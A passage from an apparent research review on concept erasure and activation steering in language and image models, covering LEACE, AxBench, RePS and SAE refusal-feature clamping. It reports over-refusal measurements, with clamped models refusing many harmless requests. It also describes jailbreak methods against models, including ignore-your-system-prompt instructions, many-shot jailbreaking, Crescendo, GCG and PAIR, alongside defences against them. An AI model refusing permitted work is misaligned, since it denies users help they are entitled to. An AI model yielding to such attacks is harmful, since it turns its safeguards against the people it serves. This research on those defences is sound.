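Many edits bring the covariance to zero, including replacing every activation with the same vector. LEACE finds the one that changes the activations least on average:

h' = h − A⁺QA(h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. A is a "whitening" matrix, (Σ^½)⁺, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. The sign ⁺ marks a pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix wherever it can be inverted. Q is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of AC, where C holds the covariances between the coordinates of h and the classes. LEACE centers and whitens the activation, picks out the part that correlates with the concept, undoes the whitening, and subtracts the result from h.

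With two classes, and if Σ has an ordinary inverse, the formula simplifies to

h' = h − c × [cᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c]

where c is the covariance between the activation and the label. By the theorem's fourth condition, c points along the difference in means. LEACE therefore deletes along the same direction as an ordinary difference-in-means ablation, but it measures differently how much to delete. In fact, ordinary ablation along the exact difference in means also satisfies the theorem, as Belrose and colleagues point out. It just changes the activations more than necessary.

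Their two-dimensional example shows the difference. The first coordinate and the concept are independent, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the second coordinate is their sum. The covariance with the concept is c = (0, 1), so both methods change only the second coordinate. The orthogonal projection sets it to zero, while LEACE sets it equal to the first coordinate.

| Activation | Concept | After orthogonal projection | After LEACE |
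|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | 1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Mean squared change | | 2 | 1 |

Both edits make the first two rows identical and the last two rows identical, so the concept is gone. LEACE changes the data half as much because the first coordinate partly predicts the second, and LEACE keeps the part of the second that the first predicts. Its projection is oblique, meaning that the points move straight up or down onto a slanted line instead of taking the shortest path to it. The theorem fixes only the direction the edit must delete, so any choice of line is allowed. Since features in a real model are usually correlated, the best choice is usually oblique.

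Oblique projections, unlike orthogonal ones, can also make activations longer. In early experiments, LEACE made the activations at certain layers of some models grow until the computation failed. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by mixing in some of the orthogonal projection whenever the total variance would otherwise rise.

### What erasure costs a language model

To test LEACE on whole language models, Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information (noun, verb and so on) from the input to every layer of seven models, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fitted the edits one layer at a time, in order, because editing one layer changes the activations that reach the next. They fitted the edits on about four million tokens and used another four million to measure how well each model still predicted text.

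They also ran two comparisons. One deleted a random subspace of the same dimension, to show how much harm any deletion does. The other used SAL, an earlier method that achieves the same guarantee with an orthogonal projection. The table gives the loss in bits per byte, where lower is better. The last column gives the loss from predicting each token from its overall frequency, without context.

| Model | No edit | Random | LEACE | SAL | Frequency only |
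|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues conclude that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech. The random control supports this conclusion, although a random subspace probably holds much less of the activations' variance than the part-of-speech subspace, which makes deleting it a smaller change. The gap between LEACE and SAL shows that some of the damage comes from the erasure method rather than from losing the concept. Even with LEACE, three of the four Pythia models did worse than frequency guessing, so applying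 the least damaging edit at every layer can still severely damage a model. Erasing a narrower concept might do far less damage, and Belrose and colleagues call for experiments on such concepts.

### Nonlinear classifiers

A small neural network can learn to do what squaring did in the one-dimensional example, and such networks often recover concepts after LEACE. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) used LEACE to erase three concepts from the middle layers of 13 language models with up to 27 billion parameters: gender in short biographies, whether an answer is safe, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A new two-layer network trained on the edited activations still beat guessing the most common class by 18 to 19 percentage points on average. Its accuracy fell to chance in only 5 of 39 cases.

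Avitan and colleagues report that linear methods had already solved sycophancy, while gender was the hardest concept to remove without losing information about a person's profession.

Nonlinear erasure aims to stop nonlinear classifiers, as well as linear ones, from recovering the concept. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) also uses a projection, but trains it to match the classes' whole distributions, whereas LEACE matches only their averages. The training objective includes a distance between distributions that is zero only when they are identical. The projection keeps r dimensions, and a smaller r removes more of the concept but also more of the other information. The method usually works better when LEACE first removes the linear signal.

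The method was tested on BERT's representations of about 400,000 biographies, each labeled with one of 28 professions. FaRM and KRaM in the table are earlier nonlinear methods.

| Edit | Gender accuracy (%) | Profession accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| FaRM | 58.8 | 55.6 |
| KRaM | 56.4 | 51.4 |
| LEACE, then projection to 150 dimensions | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| LEACE, then projection to 50 dimensions | 54.1 | 54.1 |
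| Chance | 53.5 | 33.5 |

Bringing gender prediction close to chance on BERT's representations of biographies removed 618 of their 768 dimensions and lowered profession accuracy by about 14 points. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to BERT's representations of similar biographies, it removed one dimension and lowered profession accuracy by two points.

However, how much useful information is lost in erasure depends on the model, the data and the method. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) introduces a method that removes the concept in many small steps and tries to preserve useful information at each one. On BERT, it reduced accuracy at predicting the erased concept to chance, while the best earlier methods left it 8 to 14 points higher. Complete erasure lost less useful information on representations from Llama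 and DeepSeek models than on BERT's, and less when the method knew which task to preserve. It lost more when the data were skewed, for example when one dialect dominated the happy tweets and another the sad ones. So some of the apparent conflict between hiding gender and predicting profession comes from how a particular model stores them.

Avitan and colleagues point out that Obliviator's output may have a different number of dimensions from its input, so the edited vector can't always be put back into the network to control the model. Their own method, which avoids this problem, starts with LEACE, removes differences in how the classes vary, and then repeatedly trains a nonlinear classifier and nudges each activation against it. Each nudge follows only directions in which nearby natural activations vary. The method brought 32 of 37 cases to chance with at most a three-point loss on the information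 they wanted to keep. They seem to have picked the best step for each case using the same test scores they report, which would make the result look somewhat better than it would be in use.

Unlike LEACE's proof, these results show only that particular classifiers failed, and another kind might succeed. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) checks for this by attacking its erased biographies with three more classifiers, including one that copies the label of the nearest examples. Gender accuracy came within 0.6 to 3.1 points of the accuracy of always guessing the most common class, while profession accuracy stayed above 73%. This is good evidence that the erasure withstands ordinary attacks. A general guarantee may not be achievable, though, because a representation could in principle hold the attribute in encrypted form, and Belrose and colleagues suspect that erasing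 a concept is at least as hard as extracting it.

### Networks that restore the concept

Even a perfect linear erasure holds only at the layer where it is applied. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE on the output of a transformer's first block to erase a measure of how spread out an object appears. A linear readout at that point explained 90% of the variance in the measure before the edit and none afterward. After the next attention step, a new readout explained 91%, nearly the same as in the unedited model.

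The erasure removed the measurement but not the information needed to compute it, so the next layer computed it again. The edit also made redshift harder to read, although nobody had tried to erase it, and redshift recovered only partly by the end of the encoder.

This result concerns a single quantity in a model that doesn't process language, but the mechanism should apply to any transformer that still has the information in nonlinear form or at other tokens. Scrubbing every layer prevents later layers from rebuilding the concept, but has the drawback described above. Ablating refusal at every layer serves the same purpose. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem in vision models by projecting concepts out of the final representation, where no later layer of the model can rebuild them. The edits still changed predictions on images that didn't contain the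 concept, even with the linear method that separated concepts best.

Further training can also bring back erased information. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (Eid, Slim and colleagues, September 2026) describes this problem in networks that compress images and sound for transmission. LEACE deletes the directions that reveal the attribute at the moment of fitting. If the network keeps training, it can learn to send the same information along other directions, which the original projection doesn't delete. The paper's remedy is to refit the projection every five epochs (passes through the training data) so that it accounts for changes in the network.

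Eid and colleagues argue for this failure but don't measure it directly. They compare refitting during training with a single erasure after training, using a network meant to detect smiles while hiding whether the face is male. Refitting gave 86.3% accuracy on smiles and the single erasure 60.7%, which shows that refitting helps the task. Their evidence that it also protects the attribute is weak, because switching off all the privacy terms in training, including LEACE, left an attacker's accuracy at about 55%. Later experiments that project out concepts during fine-tuning may have the same problem, since the model may learn to represent the concept in a way the projection doesn't remove.

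### Erasing a concept from an image generator

In image generators, erasing a concept usually means replacing it. The developer wants a prompt for one object or artist to produce something harmless, while all other prompts keep working. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) does this by changing the matrices through which the prompt influences the image. It chooses a new matrix W' whose output for the unwanted concept is close to the old matrix W's output for a substitute, and whose outputs for a list of preserved concepts change as little as possible. Because UCE minimizes the total error over both aims, it can do worse on one to do better on the other. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that a preserved concept is distorted more the more closely it resembles the target.

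Their alternative makes preservation an absolute condition. Let t be the vector for the target concept and s the vector for the substitute, which they obtain by projecting t onto the space spanned by some safe concepts. Let u be the part of t that is perpendicular to every preserved concept. For a single target, their solution amounts to

W' = W + W(s − t)uᵀ / (u·u)

The new matrix maps t to exactly Ws, so the target now produces what the substitute used to. It still maps each preserved concept p to Wp, because u·p is zero. The method fails only if u is zero, which happens when t is a linear combination of the preserved concepts' vectors.

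Zhang and colleagues erased ten objects, such as church and golf ball, one at a time from two image generators. They used an image classifier to measure how often the erased object still appeared and how much worse the generators became at producing the other nine.

| Model and edit | Erased object still recognized (%) | Drop for other objects (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, no edit | 85.9 | – |
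| Stable Diffusion 1.4, UCE | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, double projection | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| FLUX, no edit | 90.6 | – |
| FLUX, UCE | 23.9 | 2.2 |
| FLUX, double projection | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Results for the other objects got slightly worse, even though the proof guarantees that preserved concepts stay exactly the same. The proof covers only the word vectors, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the model adding position information to those vectors before the edited matrix processes them. On FLUX, they edited the word vectors directly, before the model added position information, and the drop was smaller.

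These scores measure the models' responses to ordinary prompts for the erased object, which is an easier test than an attempt to recover it. Under the formula, the edit changes a prompt's vector in proportion to how much of u the vector contains. The vector for a description that avoids the object's name could contain little of u, so the edit could leave it almost unchanged.

### What erasure implies about behavior

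Belrose and colleagues start from the sound principle that if no classifier of a certain kind can predict an attribute from the activations, then no model limited to the same kind of computation can use it. But the layers after the edit are nonlinear, so a guarantee that covers only linear classifiers doesn't show that those layers don't use the attribute.

Their experiment on professions shows that even a linear classifier can stay biased after erasure. They measured bias as the gap between how often a classifier recognized women's and men's professions, averaged over professions. Erasing gender from BERT's representations reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the profession classifier on the erased representations, its accuracy rose slightly, from 77.3% to 78.1%, but the gap went back up to 0.158. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees equal average scores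 only over all women and all men. The averages can still differ between female and male nurses, or between female and male surgeons, and a refitted classifier can use those differences.

A model does not necessarily use the information that a classifier can easily read from it. Linear classifiers read parts of speech best from BERT's earlier layers, but erasing parts of speech with LEACE did little harm there and the most harm at layer 11 of 12. With INLP, the harm peaked at layer 6, probably because INLP deleted hundreds of dimensions that had nothing to do with parts of speech. An experimenter who used only INLP would have drawn the wrong conclusion about where BERT uses parts of speech.

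Most of these experiments measure what a classifier can predict from activations, and few measure the text a model then generates. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* states that its own LEACE results involved no generated text.

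## Making a model mention a concept and stopping it

Everyday concepts, such as apple trees or telephone numbers, suit both kinds of edit because a judge can read a reply and decide whether it mentions the concept. Researchers have used them to test whether it is harder to make a model mention a concept or to prevent it from doing so. The answer depends on what counts as success, since an edit can stop a model from mentioning apple trees by leaving it unable to write sensible sentences.

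### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve ways of getting a model to work a given concept into its replies. For each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the researchers used 500 concepts taken from machine-written labels for SAE features. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 replies that include it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary replies. Most of the methods learn from these examples. The steered model then answered ten new instructions at 14 steering strengths. The researchers used five of the instructions to pick the best strength and the other five to compute the score.

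A language model grades each reply 0, 1 or 2 on three points: whether it contains the concept, whether it follows the instruction and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any of the three grades is zero, the score is zero. Suppose the instruction asks how to boil an egg and the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge.

| Reply | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
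|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good recipe that works in the bridge | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Good recipe with a passing mention of the bridge | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| Good recipe, no bridge | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Fluent essay on the bridge, no recipe | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |

*Steering LLMs?* (2026) explains that the benchmark takes the harmonic mean for each reply and then averages over replies. An ordinary mean would give two thirds of the full score to a model that the steering hadn't affected. The lowest possible score above zero for a reply is 1, so an average of 0.24 means at least three quarters of the replies scored zero.

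Wu, Arora and colleagues also tested how well each method detects a concept in text. The detection figure below is the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than a text without it, so random guessing would give 0.5. Both columns are averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 (a vector trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
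| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen by how well it detects | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Asking for the concept in a prompt worked best, and LoReFT, a light form of fine-tuning, came second with a score of 0.741. More surprisingly, how well a method detects a concept is a poor predictor of how well it steers. A linear classifier's direction detects concepts almost perfectly but hardly steers the model at all. Choosing SAE features by how well they detect the concept greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse.

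Wu, Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the low SAE scores partly reflect poor labels, since automatic labeling tends to describe individual words and miss more abstract features. Arad and colleagues later selected features differently and raised the SAE score on Gemma-2-9B from 0.191 to 0.546. *Steering LLMs?* claims in its full title that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, so their ranking is still disputed.

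### One vector for both jobs

AxBench tests only promotion. Some of the same researchers, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, then trained a single vector w both to promote a concept and to suppress it. Their method, RePS (reference-free preference steering), uses 72 instructions per concept, each with an ordinary reply and a reply that contains the concept. Each training step has two halves, which edit the activation differently:

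Promotion: h' = h + f·w

Suppression: h' = h − w × max(0, h·w) / (w·w)

In the promotion half, f is a randomly chosen positive strength, and training makes the reply with the concept more likely than the ordinary one. In the suppression half, training does the reverse. The suppression formula is a one-sided version of directional ablation. With w = (1, 0), both change (3, 4) to (0, 4). Ablation also changes (−2, 4) to (0, 4), but the suppression formula leaves it unchanged.

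Each half has its own training objective. For promotion, it is to increase

D = b × (log-probability per token of the concept reply) − (log-probability per token of the ordinary reply)

The weight b is at least 1 and grows when the unedited model gives the concept reply a low probability. This weighting is the main difference from BiPO, an earlier method that keeps the steered model close to the original. Wu, Yu and colleagues argue that closeness is the wrong aim, because the original model would almost never mention the Golden Gate Bridge in reply to a programming question. BiPO vectors scored between 0.17 and 0.22 on the two smaller models, far below RePS.

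A one-sided edit, which subtracts only a concept's positive contributions, also avoids a side effect of subtracting the whole concept. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes this side effect in a model whose concepts contribute directly to the score of each word in the vocabulary. If a concept contributes 3 to one word's score and −3 to another's, subtracting twice the concept lowers the first score by 6 and raises the second by 6. Unrelated words with negative contributions can then dominate the text. The one-sided edit leaves those words' scores unchanged.

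Despite this, Wu, Yu and colleagues used plain subtraction at test time, applying the trained RePS vector with a negative coefficient. Their suppression results therefore measure subtraction, not the projection used in training. The table compares the vector with prompting the model to include or avoid the concept. The two larger models are from the Gemma-3 family, and their scores cover 100 concepts.

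| Model and layer | Promotion, vector | Promotion, prompt | Suppression, vector | Suppression, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, layer 10 | 0.756 | 0.698 | 1.205 | 1.397 |
| 2B, layer 20 | 0.606 | 0.731 | 0.929 | 1.396 |
| 9B, layer 20 | 0.892 | 1.075 | 1.100 | 1.447 |
| 9B, layer 31 | 0.624 | 1.072 | 0.834 | 1.431 |
| 12B, layer 22 | 1.230 | 1.486 | 1.035 | 1.297 |
| 27B, layer 24 | 1.269 | 1.547 | 1.031 | 1.258 |

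Prompting beat the vector in all six suppression tests and in five of the six promotion tests.

The promotion and suppression scores in each row are on different scales, so they don't show that suppression is easier with small models and promotion with large ones. The suppression score replaces the concept grade with 2 minus that grade, so a good egg recipe with no bridge in it scores 0 for promotion and 2 for suppression. An unsteered model therefore starts near the bottom of the promotion scale and, on ordinary instructions, near the top of the suppression scale. To make suppression a real test, Wu, Yu and colleagues had another model rewrite the instructions to draw out the concept, so the suppression score also depends on how strongly the rewritten instructions do this.

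Prompting provides a rough baseline for comparing promotion with suppression. On the 27B model, the vector trails the prompt by 0.28 for promotion and 0.23 for suppression, and on the 12B model by 0.26 for both. On the 2B model at layer 10, the vector leads by 0.06 for promotion and trails by 0.19 for suppression. These gaps don't suggest that subtracting a vector is generally more effective than adding one.

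### Suppression under attack

The ranking changes when the user wants the model to mention the concept and the developer doesn't. Wu, Yu and colleagues took 20 rules that a program can check, such as whether a reply includes a telephone number, and tried to suppress the behavior with either a system prompt or a vector. The user's message told the model to ignore its system prompt, which came either before or after that message.

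| Model | Prompt first | Prompt last | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, layer 20 | 0.561 | 0.320 | 0.952 |
| 12B | 0.427 | 0.171 | 0.870 |
| 27B | 0.275 | 0.135 | 0.734 |

Prompts protect larger models less, probably because models that are better at following instructions also follow the attacker's more closely. The steering vector doesn't depend on the model following instructions, so a contrary instruction has less effect on it.

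At the later layers of the 2B and 9B models, however, the vector did worse than a prompt placed first. Wu, Yu and colleagues also tried many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of the model breaking the rule. Against this attack on the 12B model, the vector did much better than a prompt placed first but only about as well as one placed last. Both attacks use only text, and someone who can edit the activations could add the vector back.

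### Whether steering has caught up with prompting

Trained vectors now beat prompting on some models. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) train the vector and its strength together and add the vector at only a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt. Their best version scored 0.803 on Gemma-2-2B, against 0.698 for prompting, and 1.102 on Qwen2.5-32B, against 1.060. On Gemma-2-9B, prompting scored higher, at 1.075 to 0.905. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports even higher scores on Gemma-2-2B, 0.867 for a small "shift adapter" and 0.914 for LoRA, which trains a compact change to the weights. Its training set-up differs from the earlier ones, so the comparison with prompting is only approximate.

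Steering methods that need no training still score below prompting. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, start with a difference-in-means vector and keep only the part that lies along directions in which the target concept varies more than other concepts do. This removes features that got into the vector by accident. When they deliberately drew about 90% of the examples from one topic, an unfiltered vector's score fell from 0.565 to 0.306, while the filtered vector kept 88% of its score. In October 2026, their method scored 0.78 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.84 on Gemma-2-9B. Prompting scored 0.97 and 1.03 on the same models, and the unsteered models scored 0.16 and 0.17.

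Prompting's lead may be specific to the kind of concept in AxBench. On personality traits, Xenos and colleagues found that their vectors beat prompting in all three models they tested, scoring 83.1 out of 100 against 75.2 on Llama. Describing a temperament in a sentence is harder than asking for a mention of apple trees. But their comparison somewhat favors steering, because they tuned the vectors for each concept and used one short stock instruction as the prompt.

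A steering method can score high on AxBench and still make a model much worse at other tasks. Bao and colleagues had models solve arithmetic problems while steering them toward an unrelated concept. Qwen2.5-32B solved 97% without steering and 93% with a steering prompt. It solved 79% with their vector applied to a few tokens and only 7% with a similar vector applied to every token. Prompting was still the weakest method when the user told the model to avoid the concept, so vectors resist contrary instructions when promoting a concept as well as when suppressing one.

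### Why suppression looks easier

An edit can suppress an answer by making any other answer win, but to promote an answer it has to make that answer beat all the others. Birardi and Paulo (2026) measured this difference directly on Gemma-2-2B in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*.

Birardi and Paulo gave the model prompts such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and tried to change the answer from Austin to another state's capital. They found the relevant features with an attribution graph, which maps how features contribute to an output, and automatically grouped them under labels such as "Texas". They then subtracted twice the usual contribution of each feature tied to the old answer and added 20 times the usual contribution of each feature tied to the new one. As a control, they did the same with random sets of features from outside the labeled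 groups, matched in number and layer.

| Subject | Old answer gone, labeled features (%) | Old answer gone, random features (%) | New answer appears, labeled features (%) | New answer appears, random features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 92.8 | 83.4 | 31.4 | 4.6 |
| Authors of books | 64.4 | 88.1 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| Company founders | 64.4 | 87.4 | 23.5 | 0.5 |
| Painters | 37.8 | 74.4 | 4.4 | 0.0 |

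Random features removed the old answer in 74% to 88% of cases, and in three of the four subjects they did so more often than the labeled features. But random features almost never produced the new answer. Tuning the strength and the choice of groups raised the labeled features' success rate to between 19% and 78%, while tuning the strength of random features left theirs at 8% or lower.

Birardi and Paulo conclude that suppressing a concept requires coverage, while promoting one requires specificity. A further test on the Dallas prompt, which aimed to make the model answer "Austin" when asked about each of the other 49 states, supports the claim about promotion. Using 22 features that a person had picked and labeled worked for 38 states. The same features with shuffled labels worked for none, and the 100 most influential features, chosen without labels, worked for six.

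The figures for random feature sets overstate how easy ablation is, though. These sets included features that Birardi and Paulo amplified 20-fold as well as features they subtracted, so much of the suppression may come from the amplification. An attempt to make the model name Arkansas's capital instead of Indiana's produced "Little Rock" at a quarter of full strength, but at full strength it produced the fragment "tonode", which would still count as successfully suppressing "Indianapolis".

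Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, found a similar asymmetry when editing weights instead of activations. Rosser computed how each of 5,000 training examples would change a fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B, broke those changes into 500 recurring components, and added or subtracted five of them. The table gives the share of 100 test replies that showed each behavior, at the strength with the largest effect.

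| Behavior | Unedited (%) | Most amplified (%) | Most suppressed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulleted lists | 33 | 94 | 0 |
| Code blocks | 42 | 58 | 28 |
| Yes/no answers | 39 | 51 | 0 |
| Asking for missing input | 50 | 55 | 0 |
| Numbered lists | 58 | 59 | 8 |

All five components could suppress their behavior, but Rosser counts only two behaviors, bulleted lists and code, as substantially amplified. The asymmetry is probably smaller than it looks. Only about 60 of the 100 questions invited the behavior, which left little room to increase numbered lists from 58%. The cutoff for "substantial" is also low enough to include code, which rose by 16 points and fell by 14, but not yes/no answers, which rose by 12. Some of the drops to zero are also poor evidence of control, because the yes/no edit made the model incoherent at high strengths, and the model edited to stop asking for missing input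 just replied "Okay."

Suppressing a behavior is much harder when the reply still has to be good. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) steered replies toward six levels of thinking, from simple recall to creating something new. Every method scored below 0.51 on the AxBench scale for recall, because the model had to stop elaborating and still answer well, while the best score for the "evaluate" level was 1.399.

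Promotion also did better when the aim was accuracy. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) either strengthened the parts of Llama-2-7B's activations that helped with a task or weakened those that helped least. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, strengthening raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.8%, while weakening raised it only to 71.6%. On two other tests the gap was much smaller, at 2.2 and 0.2 points. So it may be hard to improve a model by removing things, even if removing a behavior is easy.

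### Random features as a control

Damaging a model can suppress a behavior, so a suppression result needs a control, usually a random edit of the same size, at the same layers and with the same number of features. The study of derailing replies in *From Behavior to Mechanism* passed this test. The directions it fitted on separate halves of the data had a cosine similarity of 0.82, which suggests that the method found the same direction both times. The same control matters when researchers clamp SAE features to remove knowledge, because general damage to the model can also lower its test scores.

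Some measures can't distinguish a targeted edit from a random one. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) found that suppressing a chosen feature reduced the diversity of a model's outputs to 65% of normal, and random directions of matching size reduced it by exactly the same amount. A more specific symptom of damage did distinguish the edits. Suppressing several features together produced a peculiar numeric placeholder in 7 of 72 outputs, compared with 6 of 2,400 under random directions.

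A random-vector control matters less for promotion, because a random vector is unlikely to produce the right concept by chance, but it is still useful. *Many Are My Names* (2026) added 50 random directions at each of three layers and found that 69% to 85% had no distinct effect, compared with 21% to 26% of real SAE features. The other random directions consistently shifted the text toward arbitrary themes such as "Burdens". A consistent effect therefore doesn't prove that a direction represents something the model uses.

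### Directions that work backward

Random controls catch edits whose effects are too broad, but not edits that do the opposite of what their labels suggest. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, August 2026) reported directions that detect a concept well but suppress it when added and promote it when subtracted.

They computed a difference in means for the output of each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention step. They tested five concepts, including wealth-seeking, refusal and truthfulness, in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B, and found inverted directions in all 15 combinations of concept and model. One direction in Qwen scored texts about seeking wealth higher than other texts 97% of the time, but adding more of it made the model favor wealth-seeking answers less. Earlier work had found that steering backfires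 on individual prompts, mostly with directions that detect the concept poorly, whereas these directions detect it well and backfire on average across prompts.

Torop and colleagues traced the effect to later heads that also detect the concept. Adding an ordinary direction moves those heads' outputs toward the concept, while adding an inverted one moves them away, as if the concept were absent. Researchers can use this shift to check a direction's sign before the model generates any text. The check was right for 81% of 90 directions, half of them inverted. Torop and colleagues present the shift as a symptom of inversion, not an explanation of it. They also selected the clearest examples for each combination, so the share of inverted directions in the test doesn't show how common inversion is.

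Inversion is common enough to affect inference-time intervention, a standard method that adds directions at the heads that detect a concept best, all with the same sign. Flipping the sign wherever the check came out negative improved results in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%. Inversion might also explain part of the gap between detection and steering in AxBench, although AxBench steers the residual stream and Torop and colleagues studied only individual heads.

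Their truthfulness results for Gemma show what can go wrong when nobody checks the signs of the directions. The unsteered model scored 0.71. Adding the directions to promote truthfulness left the score at 0.71, and subtracting them to suppress it raised the score to 0.75. With the signs corrected, promotion raised the score to 0.82 and suppression lowered it to 0.65.

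## Strengthening chosen features in chat models

Developers want to strengthen features such as caution or impartiality, which are harder to measure than how often a model mentions apple trees. Interest in strengthening sparse autoencoder (SAE) features grew after 2024, when Anthropic let the public talk for 24 hours to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that the model suggested spending $10 on the bridge toll and, when asked for a love story, wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge. The edit was strong enough to turn answers on almost any subject toward the bridge, which is a serious side effect for users asking about something else.

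### Turning up refusal

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien and colleagues tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft chat model, refuse more harmful requests. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the model's sixth layer, rather than computing a refusal direction by difference in means as Arditi and colleagues had. They recorded which features fired while the model refused to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail, then clamped each of the 52 candidates to 12 and counted refusals on 250 prompts. Feature 22373 had the largest and most consistent effect on harmful requests, so they used it in their main experiments.

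The table compares this feature at two clamp values with another refusal feature, number 20528, and with a system prompt that tells the model to consider safety. The first two columns use Wild Guard, a benchmark that includes many requests disguised as fiction or role-play. In a Crescendo attack, another model takes up to ten turns to lead the conversation from innocent questions to a harmful request. All figures are percentages.

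| Edit | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Crescendo attacks that succeed | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 6.0 | 55.9 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| System prompt | 69.5 | 18.1 | 29.4 | 68.0 | 83.5 |
| Feature 22373 at 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 42.7 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| Feature 22373 at 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 32.6 | 36.0 | 35.6 |
| Feature 20528 at 12 | 79.1 | 19.5 | – | 57.5 | 76.9 |

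The intended effect generalized well. A feature taken from one refusal about firebombs also made the model refuse other kinds of harmful request, and helped in long conversations. But the system prompt stopped slightly more Crescendo attacks on average and lowered the benchmark scores by almost nothing.

At a clamp value of 10, refusals of harmful requests rose by 32 points and refusals of harmless ones by 35, so the model became more likely to refuse in general rather than better at recognizing harm. Feature 20528 was more selective, raising refusals of harmful requests by 21 points and of harmless ones by 13. The main results used the feature with the largest intended effect, and they might have looked better with a more selective one.

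The loss of ability is harder to explain than the extra refusals. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, and scores fell in every category of MMLU, including mathematics. The clamped model also chose option C much more often than any other.

To test whether refusal itself caused the drop in benchmark scores, the researchers clamped a feature for Western philosophy instead. This could lower scores even more, and in one reply the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore probably comes from holding a single feature at a high value on every token, rather than from a conflict between safety and ability. They saw a similar trade-off in Llama 3.1 8B, where clamping raised refusals of harmful Wild Guard requests from 59.8% to 80.0% but lowered the GSM8K score from 78.9% to 60.7%.

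Lower clamp values reduced benchmark scores much less and still protected against one kind of attack. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is an automated attack that adds a string of text to a harmful request so that the model starts its reply with "Sure". Clamping both refusal features to 4 cut the attack's success rate from 53.8% to 13.0%, while MMLU fell by three points and GSM8K rose by two. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the added text works by suppressing refusal features, which a clamp prevents. However, they optimized the text against the model without the clamp, so an attacker who could optimize against the clamped model might do better.

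Low clamp values did little against PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request in ordinary language. Clamping feature 22373 to 6 reduced PAIR's success rate only from 91% to 82%. Reducing it to 10% required clamping the feature to 12, which also cut the GSM8K score by more than half.

### What a feature's label predicts

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) looked for a range of strengths that would change Claude 3 Sonnet's behavior without reducing its ability. It tested 29 features related to social bias and politics, adding each one at strengths from −20 to 20. Accuracy on MMLU and on PubMedQA, a test of medical knowledge, held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The limits were much the same for all 29 features.

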